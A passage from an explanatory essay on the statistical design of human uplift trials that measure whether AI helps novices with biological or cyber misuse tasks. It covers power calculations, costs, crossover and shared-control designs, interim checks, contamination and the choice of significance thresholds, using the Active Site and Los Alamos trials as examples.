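Detecting a tripling of the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 12,400 people, with about 6 expected successes in the control arm and 19 in the AI arm. At those rates, a trial the size of Active Site's would record no successes in either arm nearly three times out of four. Ruling out a tripling from 0.1% when AI truly has no effect takes even more people, about 10,200 per arm or 20,400 in total.

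Researchers could instead try to put an upper bound on the success rate in the AI arm alone, since uplift in percentage points cannot exceed that rate. By the rule of three, the bound would be 0.3% if 1,000 people with AI all failed. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, all 1,000 would fail only 37% of the time.

No realistic trial of complete attacks can therefore rule out a change of this size. Attempts to break into computers are cheap and frequent, so a small increase in the success rate can produce many more intrusions. Serious attempts to build a biological weapon are much rarer, but a single success could do so much harm that a small increase still matters. In both cases, researchers can defend a margin of a few percentage points only if they also estimate the number of attempts.

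### Does novice uplift matter most?

Some critics argue that even a precise trial of novices would study the wrong people. They expect AI to help experts with dangerous work before it helps novices, because experts know what to ask, recognise bad answers and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. If so, regulators who wait for novices to succeed will act too late. Past attackers also included trained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

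Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in Active Site's trial may have failed because they could not recognise wrong or incomplete advice, and they contrast this with reports that AI speeds up trained researchers' work. If they are right, a null result for novices is weak evidence about the effect on experts. The main trials did not test experts. Active Site admitted only beginners, and Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded people with medium or high skill.

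The usual argument for worrying more about novices than experts is that there are far more of them. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology doctorates would have about 300 dangerous novices and an average of 0.2 dangerous experts. If AI doubled the experts' success rate from 20% to 40%, it would add 0.04 expected successes. A rise of just 0.013 percentage points in the novices' success rate would add the same number. This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want such an attack, which the historical cases call into question. Under these assumptions, no feasible trial could show that novice uplift is the smaller problem, because none could rule out a rise that small.

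Experts may not always benefit from AI before novices do. In RAND's cyber trial, the estimated gain on the easiest chain was larger for novices than for technical participants, but the data were too imprecise to establish a difference. AI may help experts most on tasks where they can check its advice, and novices most on tasks it can do itself.

Novice trials remain useful because people's existing beliefs about novices influence their estimates of risk. Active Site's result led many forecasters to lower their estimates. The gap between question scores and laboratory success also matters for other threats where developers rely on question sets.

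In its post, METR accepts that the trial covers only one kind of threat and calls for pilot studies of expert uplift now. These will be harder to run because experts are scarce and differ from one another much more than beginners do, and because success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Until such trials exist, decisions about experts have to rest on weaker evidence such as red teaming, because an upper limit on novice uplift is evidence only about novices.

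## What precision costs and which designs buy it

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR compares this with the cost of two sets of biology questions for AI models, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). A large laboratory trial is therefore within the range that funders already pay for biology tests. Developers can rerun a question set on every new model, which they cannot do with a trial. But models now beat experts on most question sets within months, and a set then loses much of its value if developers were using it to show that models were worse than experts.

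### The price of a larger trial

METR considers people who can run such trials scarcer than funding, especially those good at running operations. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting volunteers. METR suggests that AI companies could pool contributions or that government AI safety institutes could run trials themselves.

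The $1.9 million total works out to about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. The average participant attended 37 four-hour sessions, so each hour of participation cost about $84. One more participant would have cost less than the average, because the team had already paid for the task design, ethics approval and analysis code, but it is hard to say how much less. METR writes that most costs are fixed, but it is referring to giving already recruited participants another AI model, which takes no extra bench space or pay. Another participant needs pay for up to 156 hours, plus materials, space and supervision. At an assumed $20 an hour, the pay alone comes to about $3,100.

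The table shows the total cost of trials three and five times as large under different assumptions about the fixed share.

| Fixed share of the $1.9 million | Cost of each added participant | 459 people | 765 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,400 | $5.7 million | $9.5 million |
| Half | $6,200 | $3.8 million | $5.7 million |
| 70% | $3,700 | $3.0 million | $4.2 million |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since it leaves only about $600 per person for everything except pay. If half the cost is fixed, $3.8 million would buy a trial with about 77% power to detect a doubling from Active Site's base rate of 6.6%. A $5.7 million trial, which is three times the cost of the original trial and about twice the cost of LAB-Bench, could probably rule out a doubling if AI made no difference.

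These estimates assume that the laboratory has enough space for everyone. Active Site's participants worked in morning and afternoon shifts, so the benches served about 76 people at a time. A trial with five times as many participants would need five such laboratories, or five eight-week rounds in the same one.

Other kinds of trial could cost more per person. Sperisen and colleagues expect hacking tests with live defenders to be significantly more complex and expensive than tests against passive targets. Experts' time is expensive too. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

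### Trials are slower than model releases

According to METR, AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Active Site's laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out in that time. Hong and colleagues added two of them to the AI arm, one with 12 of the 39 sessions left and the other with five left. They published the results almost eight months after the first session.

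METR therefore proposes running in-depth trials alongside the release process, perhaps twice a year at first. Developers would still test each model with question sets, and would use the trials to check whether those sets can be trusted. Two trials of Active Site's size would cost $3.8 million a year at the original price, and less if the organisers reused the tasks. METR limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. After a worrying result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

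METR suggests a continuous trial, which recruits new participants as new models appear, for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. This would keep the evidence current, but each model would get only a small share of the sample. Suppose such a trial enrols 300 people a year and a new model replaces the old one every three months. Each model then has about 38 people per arm, enough to detect a rise from 6.6% to about 27% with 80% power. Pooling the whole year gives 150 per arm, but the result is then an average across four models.

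The organisers would also have to keep assigning people to the control arm. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with AI. If researchers compared December's AI arm with June's control arm, they would count that change as an effect of the new model.

### Getting more from each participant

Some people would do well with or without AI, and these differences add noise to the comparison. If researchers measure skill before the trial, they can subtract the part of each result that it predicts:

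people needed with adjustment = people needed without adjustment × (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in results that the earlier measurement explains. Suppose a planning trial needs 50 people per arm to detect a 10-point rise when scores have a standard deviation of 20. If a preliminary test has a correlation of 0.5 with the final score, R² is 0.25 and the trial needs 38 people per arm. With a correlation of 0.7, it needs 26. The preliminary test takes an hour or two per person, which is well worth it when the outcome is a score.

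Adjusting for baseline ability helps much less when success is rare. In Active Site's control arm, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. By a rough calculation, a predictor of that strength explains about 9% of the variation in outcomes when 55% of people complete a task, but only about 3% when 6.6% do. In the second case, adjustment would reduce the sample needed by two or three people per arm out of 76. A short practical test might predict success better, though it would also give complete beginners some practice.

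Researchers should take these measurements before random assignment and choose in advance which ones to use. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had started work. That is harmless for fixed traits such as age, but a week with a chatbot could change how people rate their own skills.

Testing each person both with and without AI saves more. Compared with a trial that has two separate arms:

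people needed = people in the two-arm trial × (1 − ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two results. Measuring each person twice halves the number of people needed, and comparing people with themselves removes the differences in ability that ρ represents. If ρ is 0.5, the planning trial needs 25 people instead of 100. Each person works twice, so the researchers pay for 50 sessions instead of 100.

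The weakness of this crossover design is that people learn. Randomizing the order cancels out ordinary practice effects if practice helps equally in both orders, but it does not cancel out what people learn from the AI and keep after they lose access to it. Suppose those who have AI first retain 40% of its benefit in their second session. The measured effect is then 60% of the true effect in that group and 100% in the group that has AI second, which averages to 80%. Adding participants narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this bias.

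Crossover designs therefore suit short, separate problems, such as the question sets used by Zhang and colleagues or the programs in the reverse-engineering experiment. They do not suit the laboratory tasks, because someone who has kept cells alive for several generations with a chatbot's help is no longer a novice in the second half of the trial.

### Several AI arms, one control arm

Researchers who want to compare several models with the internet do not need a new control arm for each. If a two-arm trial needs n people per arm, K separate trials need 2Kn people, while K AI arms that share one control arm need (K + 1)n. For three models and 100 people per arm, that is 400 people instead of 600. The total is lowest when the control arm is √K times as large as each AI arm:

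minimum total = n × (1 + √K)² / 2

For three models this gives 373 people, with about 79 in each AI arm and 137 in the control arm. This unequal split needs slightly fewer people than equal arms would, at no extra cost.

However, sharing a control arm makes the comparisons depend on each other. If that arm does badly by chance, all three models look more dangerous than they are. Researchers also have to correct for testing three models if they want to limit the chance of even one false alarm.

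The saving disappears if a team divides a fixed number of people into more arms. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three arms and found no significant uplift. With ten people per arm, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power only for differences of 1.1 standard deviations or more. Two arms of 15 would have lowered that threshold to 0.9.

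Offering several models to the same AI arm, as Active Site did, is even cheaper, but it measures only their combined effect, not the effect of any one model.

### Looking at the results early

A trial can also use fewer participants by stopping once the answer is clear. But testing at the 5% level both halfway and at the end raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%. Interim analysis plans prevent this by making the early test stricter. The O'Brien-Fleming plan, a common choice, requires a one-sided p-value below about 0.9% halfway or below 4.7% at the end. Its maximum sample is less than 2% larger than that of a trial tested only at the end. If the effect is as large as the planners assumed, about 27% of trials stop halfway, and the average number of participants falls by about 12%.

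That saving is only available if participants enter the trial in successive groups. Active Site randomized everyone in a single batch, so by the time half the results were in, it had already paid for nearly all the laboratory work. Stopping a misuse trial early because AI seems useless is also a poor choice, since it would leave a null result from half the planned sample, with an interval that may be too wide to rule out a dangerous effect.

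A more useful early check for this field is to count successes in both arms combined, without revealing who is in which arm, and compare the total with the plan. Active Site's plan implied an overall success rate of about 30%, or 12 successes among the first 40 people. At the rate the trial observed, there would have been two or three. The team could then have recruited more people or changed the tasks without knowing whether AI was helping, and with little effect on the false positive rate.

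### Finding out how hard the task is

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or more time for participants, since expert consultation and pilot testing had made the tasks look easier than they were. A pilot of the control condition needs no AI, so new models do not make it obsolete. But even a pilot of 50 people measures a rare success rate imprecisely. If 3 succeed, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 2% to 16%. Detecting a doubling would take about 900 people per arm at the bottom of that range and about 85 at the top. At $6,200 per person, the pilot would cost $310,000 and still leave the required sample size uncertain. It would reliably show that the true rate was far below 30%, but a hidden-arm check in the main trial would show the same thing using participants whose results also count toward the trial.

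One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants. The agents could expose badly designed tasks cheaply, but they cannot show how often a beginner contaminates a cell culture. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes a more ambitious case for simulated people. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it calculates power of 52% with 100 human responses and over 99.9% with 1,000 generated ones. The arithmetic is right, but the generated responses give a precise estimate of how a language model imitates novices, and generating more of them does not correct errors in the imitation. Uplift trials are needed because we do not know how real people will behave.

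Choosing a task of moderate difficulty reduces the number of participants needed far more than running a pilot does. Active Site found that it could detect differences better in individual tasks and steps, where success rates were closer to 50%. The table shows how many participants are needed for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level if AI doubles the odds of success.

| Base rate | Rate in the AI arm | People per arm |
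|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 959 |
| 6.6% | 12.4% | 315 |
| 20% | 33% | 133 |
| 50% | 67% | 105 |
| 80% | 89% | 202 |

Researchers can raise the base rate by making the task easier, but the result is then weaker evidence about a hard project. Giving participants more time could raise the base rate without changing the task. Suppose 16 weeks instead of eight raised it from 6.6% to 20%. The trial would need 133 people per arm instead of 315, but each would work twice as long, so total laboratory time would fall only from about 49,000 to 41,000 hours per arm. Nobody knows whether eight more weeks would help that much, and more new AI models would be released during the longer trial.

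### Combining trials

Pooling several modest trials can give a precise estimate. When k trials are equally precise and estimate the same effect, the standard error of their average is the standard error of one trial divided by √k. The logarithm of Active Site's risk ratio had a standard error of about 0.65. Averaging four such trials would reduce it to 0.33, and if they found no effect on average, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.53 to 1.9, which excludes a doubling.

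Trials of different models will not estimate the same effect, though. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of τ, the formula becomes:

standard error of the average = √[(SE² + τ²) / k]

With τ at 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the interval for the same four trials widens to between 0.45 and 2.2, which again includes a doubling. A realistic interval would be even wider, because τ would be very uncertain after four trials. At $1.9 million each, the four would cost $7.6 million, more than a single trial five times as large would cost under the half-fixed assumption. But they would show whether the effect was growing from one generation of models to the next, which a single trial cannot do.

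Existing trials are too different to combine in this way. Their outcomes range from plan scores and correct answers to completed steps and finished laboratory work, and they used models from 2023 to 2025. Future trials would be easier to combine if they used the same tasks. Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that a common library of tasks would bring "huge economies of scale", since no organisation would have to bear the full cost of developing the tasks.

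They also suggest using staggered product releases. If a company gives some customers a new model weeks before others, for reasons unrelated to the customers, the late group serves as a control arm at almost no extra cost. This could produce very large samples for office work or programming. It is much less promising for biological misuse, because ordinary customers do not attempt the relevant tasks.

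### What drains power

Planners can also lose precision they have paid for. If a share c of the control arm secretly uses AI and gains its full benefit, the measured effect shrinks to 1 − c of the true one. Because the required sample depends on the square of the effect, it grows by a factor of:

1 / (1 − c)²

With c at 20%, the effect shrinks by a fifth and the trial needs 1/0.64, or 1.56 times as many people. For a trial of Active Site's size, that means 86 more participants, or about $530,000 at $6,200 each. The increase can be slightly larger with a yes-or-no endpoint. If AI raises success from 20% to 40%, the trial needs 102 people per arm instead of 62.

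Adding participants restores power, but the estimate is still too low. Researchers who know c can divide the estimate by 1 − c, which turns a measured 8 points into 10. The confidence interval widens by the same factor, so the correction recovers no power.

Preventing control participants from secretly using AI is therefore worth considerable effort. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops it provided and on its network. Four control participants (5%) admitted using AI anyway, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if these four had received the full benefit of AI in every session, the required sample would have grown by only about 11%, so their AI use explains very little of the trial's low power.

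Other remedies for cheating have side effects. Some interviewees recommended monitoring the control arm and removing people who break the rules, or offering an amnesty after the study so that people admit to cheating. But those who cheat may be the most determined or the most stuck, and removing them makes the arms less comparable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, flat hourly pay gave participants little reason to cheat but also little reason to try hard. Real attackers would be highly motivated, but if researchers use prizes to imitate that motivation, they also give the control arm a reason to use a chatbot.

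A trial needs more people if it counts dropouts as failures than if it excludes them. At Active Site's dropout rate of 16%, a trial designed to detect a rise in success from 20% to 40% must recruit 74 people per arm if people drop out at random and it excludes them, and 80 if it counts them as failures. Counting them is usually worth the six extra people per arm. If a chatbot keeps discouraged participants going, fewer people quitting is part of its effect, and an analysis of only those who stayed would miss it. Counting dropouts does measure something slightly different, which is the success rate among everyone given AI, including those who give up. That suits a question about attackers, who also give up, but less so if volunteers leave for unrelated reasons, such as starting a summer job.

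Model refusals can shrink the measured effect, because an AI arm that gets no answers resembles a control arm. Whether this is a problem depends on the research question. If researchers want to know how much a released product helps an ordinary user, the smaller effect is correct, since refusals are part of the product. Measuring what the model could do for someone who gets around its safeguards requires a version without them, as Active Site had. Recruiting more people is no substitute, because the trial would still measure the effect with safeguards in place. Safeguards can also change during a trial. One interviewee described the same model refusing more often after an unannounced update, which is why some want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study.

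Participants' weak AI skills raise the same issue. Suppose AI lifts success from 20% to 40% among the half of participants who use it well, and does nothing for the rest. Average success with AI is then only 30%, and the trial needs 229 people per arm instead of 62. That average is correct for today's novices, but a developer may care more about users a year after release, when more of them will have learned to use the model. The developer could screen volunteers with a short test and admit only the skilled half, testing about 250 people to find the 124 it needs. This is much cheaper than enrolling 458, but the result applies only to people with that skill.

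The other option is to train participants, although it is unclear how much training is enough. After Active Site's four-hour course, use of the models still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) per person. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), so practice could make no difference or help a great deal.

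## Whether uplift studies should aim for statistical power

Larger samples and better designs are worthwhile only if uplift studies should aim for precision, and some researchers doubt that they should. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that these studies should describe how AI changes people's work, and that formal tests of whether it helps do not make sense. They reached this view after running a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory.

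### A pilot with ten people

The volunteers were ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned five to use only the internet and the other five to use ChatGPT o1 as well. Each volunteer had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria, get the bacteria to make a protein and prepare a sample for a machine that could confirm the protein was there. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

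| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT | One-sided p-value (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Machine confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

With five people per arm, Fisher's exact test gives a significant result only if the arms differ by at least four successes. If ChatGPT had raised the true success rate from 20% to 60%, the pilot would have had 14% power. Even for a rise from 20% to 100%, power would have been only 74%. The 95% interval for the difference on the first attempt runs from about −16 to 73 percentage points. The results are consistent with uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but also with no uplift.

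Some of the pilot's problems were unrelated to its size. In early test runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. They found it distracting, and it often told them to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. The team switched to o1, which seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, so volunteers who finished may have had help. The task was also too easy to separate the arms well, since three of the five people without AI eventually finished it.

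Romero-Severson and colleagues would prefer a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such a task requires few participants if AI helps a lot. If nobody in the control arm can succeed and half the AI arm can, ten people per arm give about 80% power. If AI raises the success rate only to 5%, the same power requires about 130 people per arm. Active Site's core sequence was such a task, but nearly everyone failed it with AI too.

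### The case for description

The argument against formal testing is that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, that the outcome is too hard to measure, and that nobody who uses these studies faces a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer.

Differences between people are a weak reason to give up on testing. For a yes-or-no endpoint, the variance in the sample-size formula, p(1 − p), depends only on the average success rate, so it already includes these differences.

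The same differences between people also affect descriptive studies. If a problem affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of five users runs into it is 83%. For a problem that affects 10%, the chance is only 41%, and observers would need 29 users for a 95% chance of seeing it. Five users are enough to discover common problems, but not to estimate how common they are. Observers also need a control arm to tell which mistakes AI caused.

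The pilot is evidence against the claim that outcomes are too hard to measure. A machine checked the final samples, and in each arm it failed to confirm the protein for one person who appeared to have finished. Active Site's much longer trial also measured outcomes objectively. It is much harder to establish what a laboratory success implies about a real attack, but that difficulty applies to descriptive studies too.

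The premise about decisions was already doubtful when the paper appeared in December 2025. Earlier that year, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous level of help from the model. A developer's safety framework hosted by METR (2025) sorts models into risk tiers, specifies safeguards for each tier and sets out a process for deciding whether to proceed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI must write such a framework before releasing a model covered by the code's safety chapter. The framework must include risk categories and the events that trigger an evaluation.

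No single trial settles these decisions. Developers combine several kinds of evidence and can add safeguards or restrict access instead of cancelling a release, but the choice among these responses still depends on how large the uplift is. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical decision rule in which a model moves to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. The Los Alamos pilot would meet that condition on first attempts, where the gap was 40 points, but not on confirmed samples, where it was 20. A trial with 25 people per arm would still show a gap of 30 points or more about one time in five if the true rise were from 20% to 40%.

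Description is more persuasive as a complement to testing than as a replacement for it. A few days of observation showed that the voice and video version was badly suited to the task, so a large trial would have given a precise estimate for an unsuitable tool. Watching people work can also suggest safeguards. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. But to find out whether such refusals reduce uplift, researchers would have to compare people who face them with people who do not.

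Adding participants makes a trial's estimate more precise, but it does not address two other limits on what the trial can show. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers must restrict a misuse scenario to one pathway to study it, and that finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on other pathways. The same practitioner noted that studies measure how well people use AI now, while decision-makers often want to know how well people will use it a few years after release.

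As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the number of people in the AI arm should be about the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If a dedicated attacker gives up after 1% of failures, the arm should have about 100 people. Such an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average if all of them failed, so the arm roughly imitates one attacker's persistence. But one person's repeated attempts are not independent. Also, if AI enables success in 1% of cases, an arm of 100 has only a 63% chance of recording at least one success.

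Their longer-term proposal depends on statistical power. They recommend running one or more large studies, possibly through a consortium, to find exactly where and how uplift occurs, then using the findings to design a cheaper test for new models. Identifying the steps where AI helps requires a reliable comparison at each step, which takes more data than a single overall comparison.

### The case for strict tests

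*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05, with sample sizes planned accordingly. Its reasons are that researchers in a new field have many ways to analyse their data, and that early false positives set bad precedents for later studies and deployment decisions. The guidelines allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for very large pre-registered studies. They also recommend reporting exact p-values and grading the strength of evidence with labels such as "suggestive" or "strong".

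A stricter threshold helps most when few of the effects that researchers test are real. Suppose they test 110 possible effects with 80% power, and ten are real. They will detect eight of those. At the 5% level, the 100 effects that are not real will also produce about five significant results, so 38% of all significant results will be false. At the 0.5% level, the share falls to 6%. If half of the 110 effects are real, however, the share is only 6% even at the 5% level. AI quite plausibly helps novices at least a little with many tasks, so the share for uplift studies at the 5% level may be closer to 6% than to 38%.

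Power also affects how strongly a significant result supports a real effect. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) recommend that researchers report their design's "rejection ratio", which is the chance of a significant result if the effect exists divided by the chance if it does not. At the 5% significance level, the ratio is 16 for a trial with 80% power and 4 for a trial with 20% power, so a significant result from the weaker trial is much less convincing.

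The next table shows how a stricter test raises the cost of a trial with 80% power to detect a doubling from Active Site's base rate of 6.6%. The estimates assume, as in the earlier illustration, that half of Active Site's $1.9 million cost was fixed.

| Test | People per arm | Approximate total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 5% level | 251 | $4.1 million |
| Two-sided, 5% level | 318 | $4.9 million |
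| One-sided, 0.5% level | 473 | $6.8 million |
| Two-sided, 0.5% level | 539 | $7.6 million |

A trial with only 251 people per arm would have 38% power at the two-sided 0.5% level. As in other underpowered trials, any statistically significant effect it produced would be an overestimate. For endpoints measured as scores, the guidelines suggest planning to detect 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if researchers have no better basis for choosing an effect size. At the two-sided 0.5% level, that requires 167 to 296 people per arm, while the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 people in total.

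In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) object to a similar proposal for science in general. They point out that nobody knows what share of tested effects is real, and that the answer depends on which hypotheses one counts. Larger samples would also leave less money for replications and push researchers towards people who are easy to recruit, such as students. Relying on easily recruited people is a serious problem in misuse research, which already does so heavily. Lakens and colleagues want researchers to justify their threshold before each study, ideally by weighing the consequences of the possible errors, and they note that the best threshold may be above or below 5%.

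The stricter standard seems a reasonable way to label claims from results already published. The fourfold odds ratio that Zhang and colleagues found for biology questions is almost six standard errors from no effect, so it passes easily. The faster program analysis among novices in the reverse-engineering experiment (p = 0.03) would count as suggestive, which is fair for a result from 24 people. But overconfident conclusions from null results, such as the one Mouton and colleagues drew from 12 teams, can also set bad precedents.

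According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and experts should review and pilot them before anyone uses them to design studies or inform governance.

### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

A standard for claiming that an effect exists need not be the standard for acting on it. Witt, a psychologist who has analysed significance thresholds as a problem of detecting signals in noise, stresses that researchers should weigh misses as well as false alarms. For a decision-maker, the expected loss from a threshold is:

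expected loss = P(harmless) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + P(dangerous) × (1 − power) × cost of a miss

Suppose a model is either harmless or raises participants' success rate from 20% to 40%, and the decision-maker gives the dangerous case a 20% probability. A trial with 62 people per arm has 80% power at the one-sided 5% level. The table gives the threshold that minimises expected loss for different losses from a wrong decision.

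| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best one-sided threshold | Chance of detecting the danger |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3% | 41% |
| Equal | 3.6% | 75% |
| 10 times | 19% | 95% |
| 100 times | 52% | 99% |

For a trial of this size, a threshold near 0.5% is right only for someone who considers false alarms much worse than misses. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is almost the same as the one set by reversing the burden of proof. A non-inferiority test at the 5% level with a margin of 20 points would flag a harmless model 20% of the time and miss a dangerous one 5% of the time. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the decision-maker should treat the model as dangerous unless the AI arm does slightly worse than the control arm. At that point the decision depends mostly on the prior and the losses, and little on the trial's result.

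Witt found that the best threshold also depends on sample size. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, quadrupling the number of participants lowers the best threshold from 19% to about 1%. A large trial can therefore use a strict threshold and still miss few real dangers, but a small trial that does so will miss most of them.

Loose significance thresholds also produce more false alarms, which can keep people from using models that would benefit them. At a threshold of 19%, a developer that tested ten harmless models would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. Failing to detect real uplift does more harm when the model is openly released, because the developer cannot recall it.

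The Los Alamos pilot shows how the same weak result can justify different decisions. On the first attempt, one of five people succeeded without AI and three of five with it. That result is about 2.4 times as probable if the true rates are 20% and 60% as it is if both are 40%. This ratio is a Bayes factor, which Bayarri and colleagues recommend reporting with the results of a study. A decision-maker who gave the large effect a 10% probability before the pilot should now give it 21%:

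odds after the pilot = (0.10 / 0.90) × 2.4 = 0.27, or a probability of 21%

If missing the effect would be five times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability of the effect exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. The pilot would therefore change the decision, even though its p-value is 0.26. Someone who considers the two errors equally bad would not add safeguards, because they would need a probability above 50%. Someone who accepts the five-to-one weighting but starts from a probability of 2% would not add them either, because the pilot would raise that probability only to about 5%.

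The factor of 2.4 overstates the evidence, because the hypothetical rates of 20% and 60% match the observed ones. The result also depends on which outcome is used. With confirmed samples, where there were two successes against three, the probability would stay close to 10% and the first decision-maker would not add safeguards. Anyone who plans to act on weak evidence has even more reason to choose the outcome, the prior and the losses before seeing the data.

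### Intervals, forecasts and statements of power

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting the size of the effect and their uncertainty, and leaving decision-makers to set the threshold for action. The 2026 guidelines recommend this alongside their strict threshold. Under the guidelines, researchers should report effects in their original units with 95% intervals, and state in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. The guidelines also recommend using chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain how an effect arose, which is much of what Romero-Severson and colleagues want.

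An interval is easier to interpret if people have registered their expectations first. Active Site's forecasts, for example, showed which expectations the result contradicted. One practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that, before a study, researchers should ask domain experts and decision-makers how well its tasks represent the real problem, and should record what each possible result would imply. This makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards by calling the tasks unrealistic.

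STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has an appendix of provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It advises evaluators to be clear about what a study does and does not have enough power to show, especially if limited resources led to a small sample. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion about a model, and whether they had registered these conditions publicly or with a credible third party. They want developers to forecast how much the model's performance may improve over the next three to six months, or over the next 12 to 24 months if they are releasing it openly.

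For the Los Alamos pilot, such a statement would be that even the largest possible improvement from a base rate of 20% could not have given it 80% power. For Active Site's trial, it would be that, at a base rate of 6.6%, the trial would probably detect a rise of 15 percentage points but miss a doubling of that rate. Each statement takes one sentence, and developers could publish it even when they withhold the details of their tasks.

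Developers should also register in advance whether they will tighten safeguards, run a larger trial or release as planned if the interval includes both harmless and dangerous effects. Small trials will often produce such an interval, and a power statement does not determine how a developer should respond to it.
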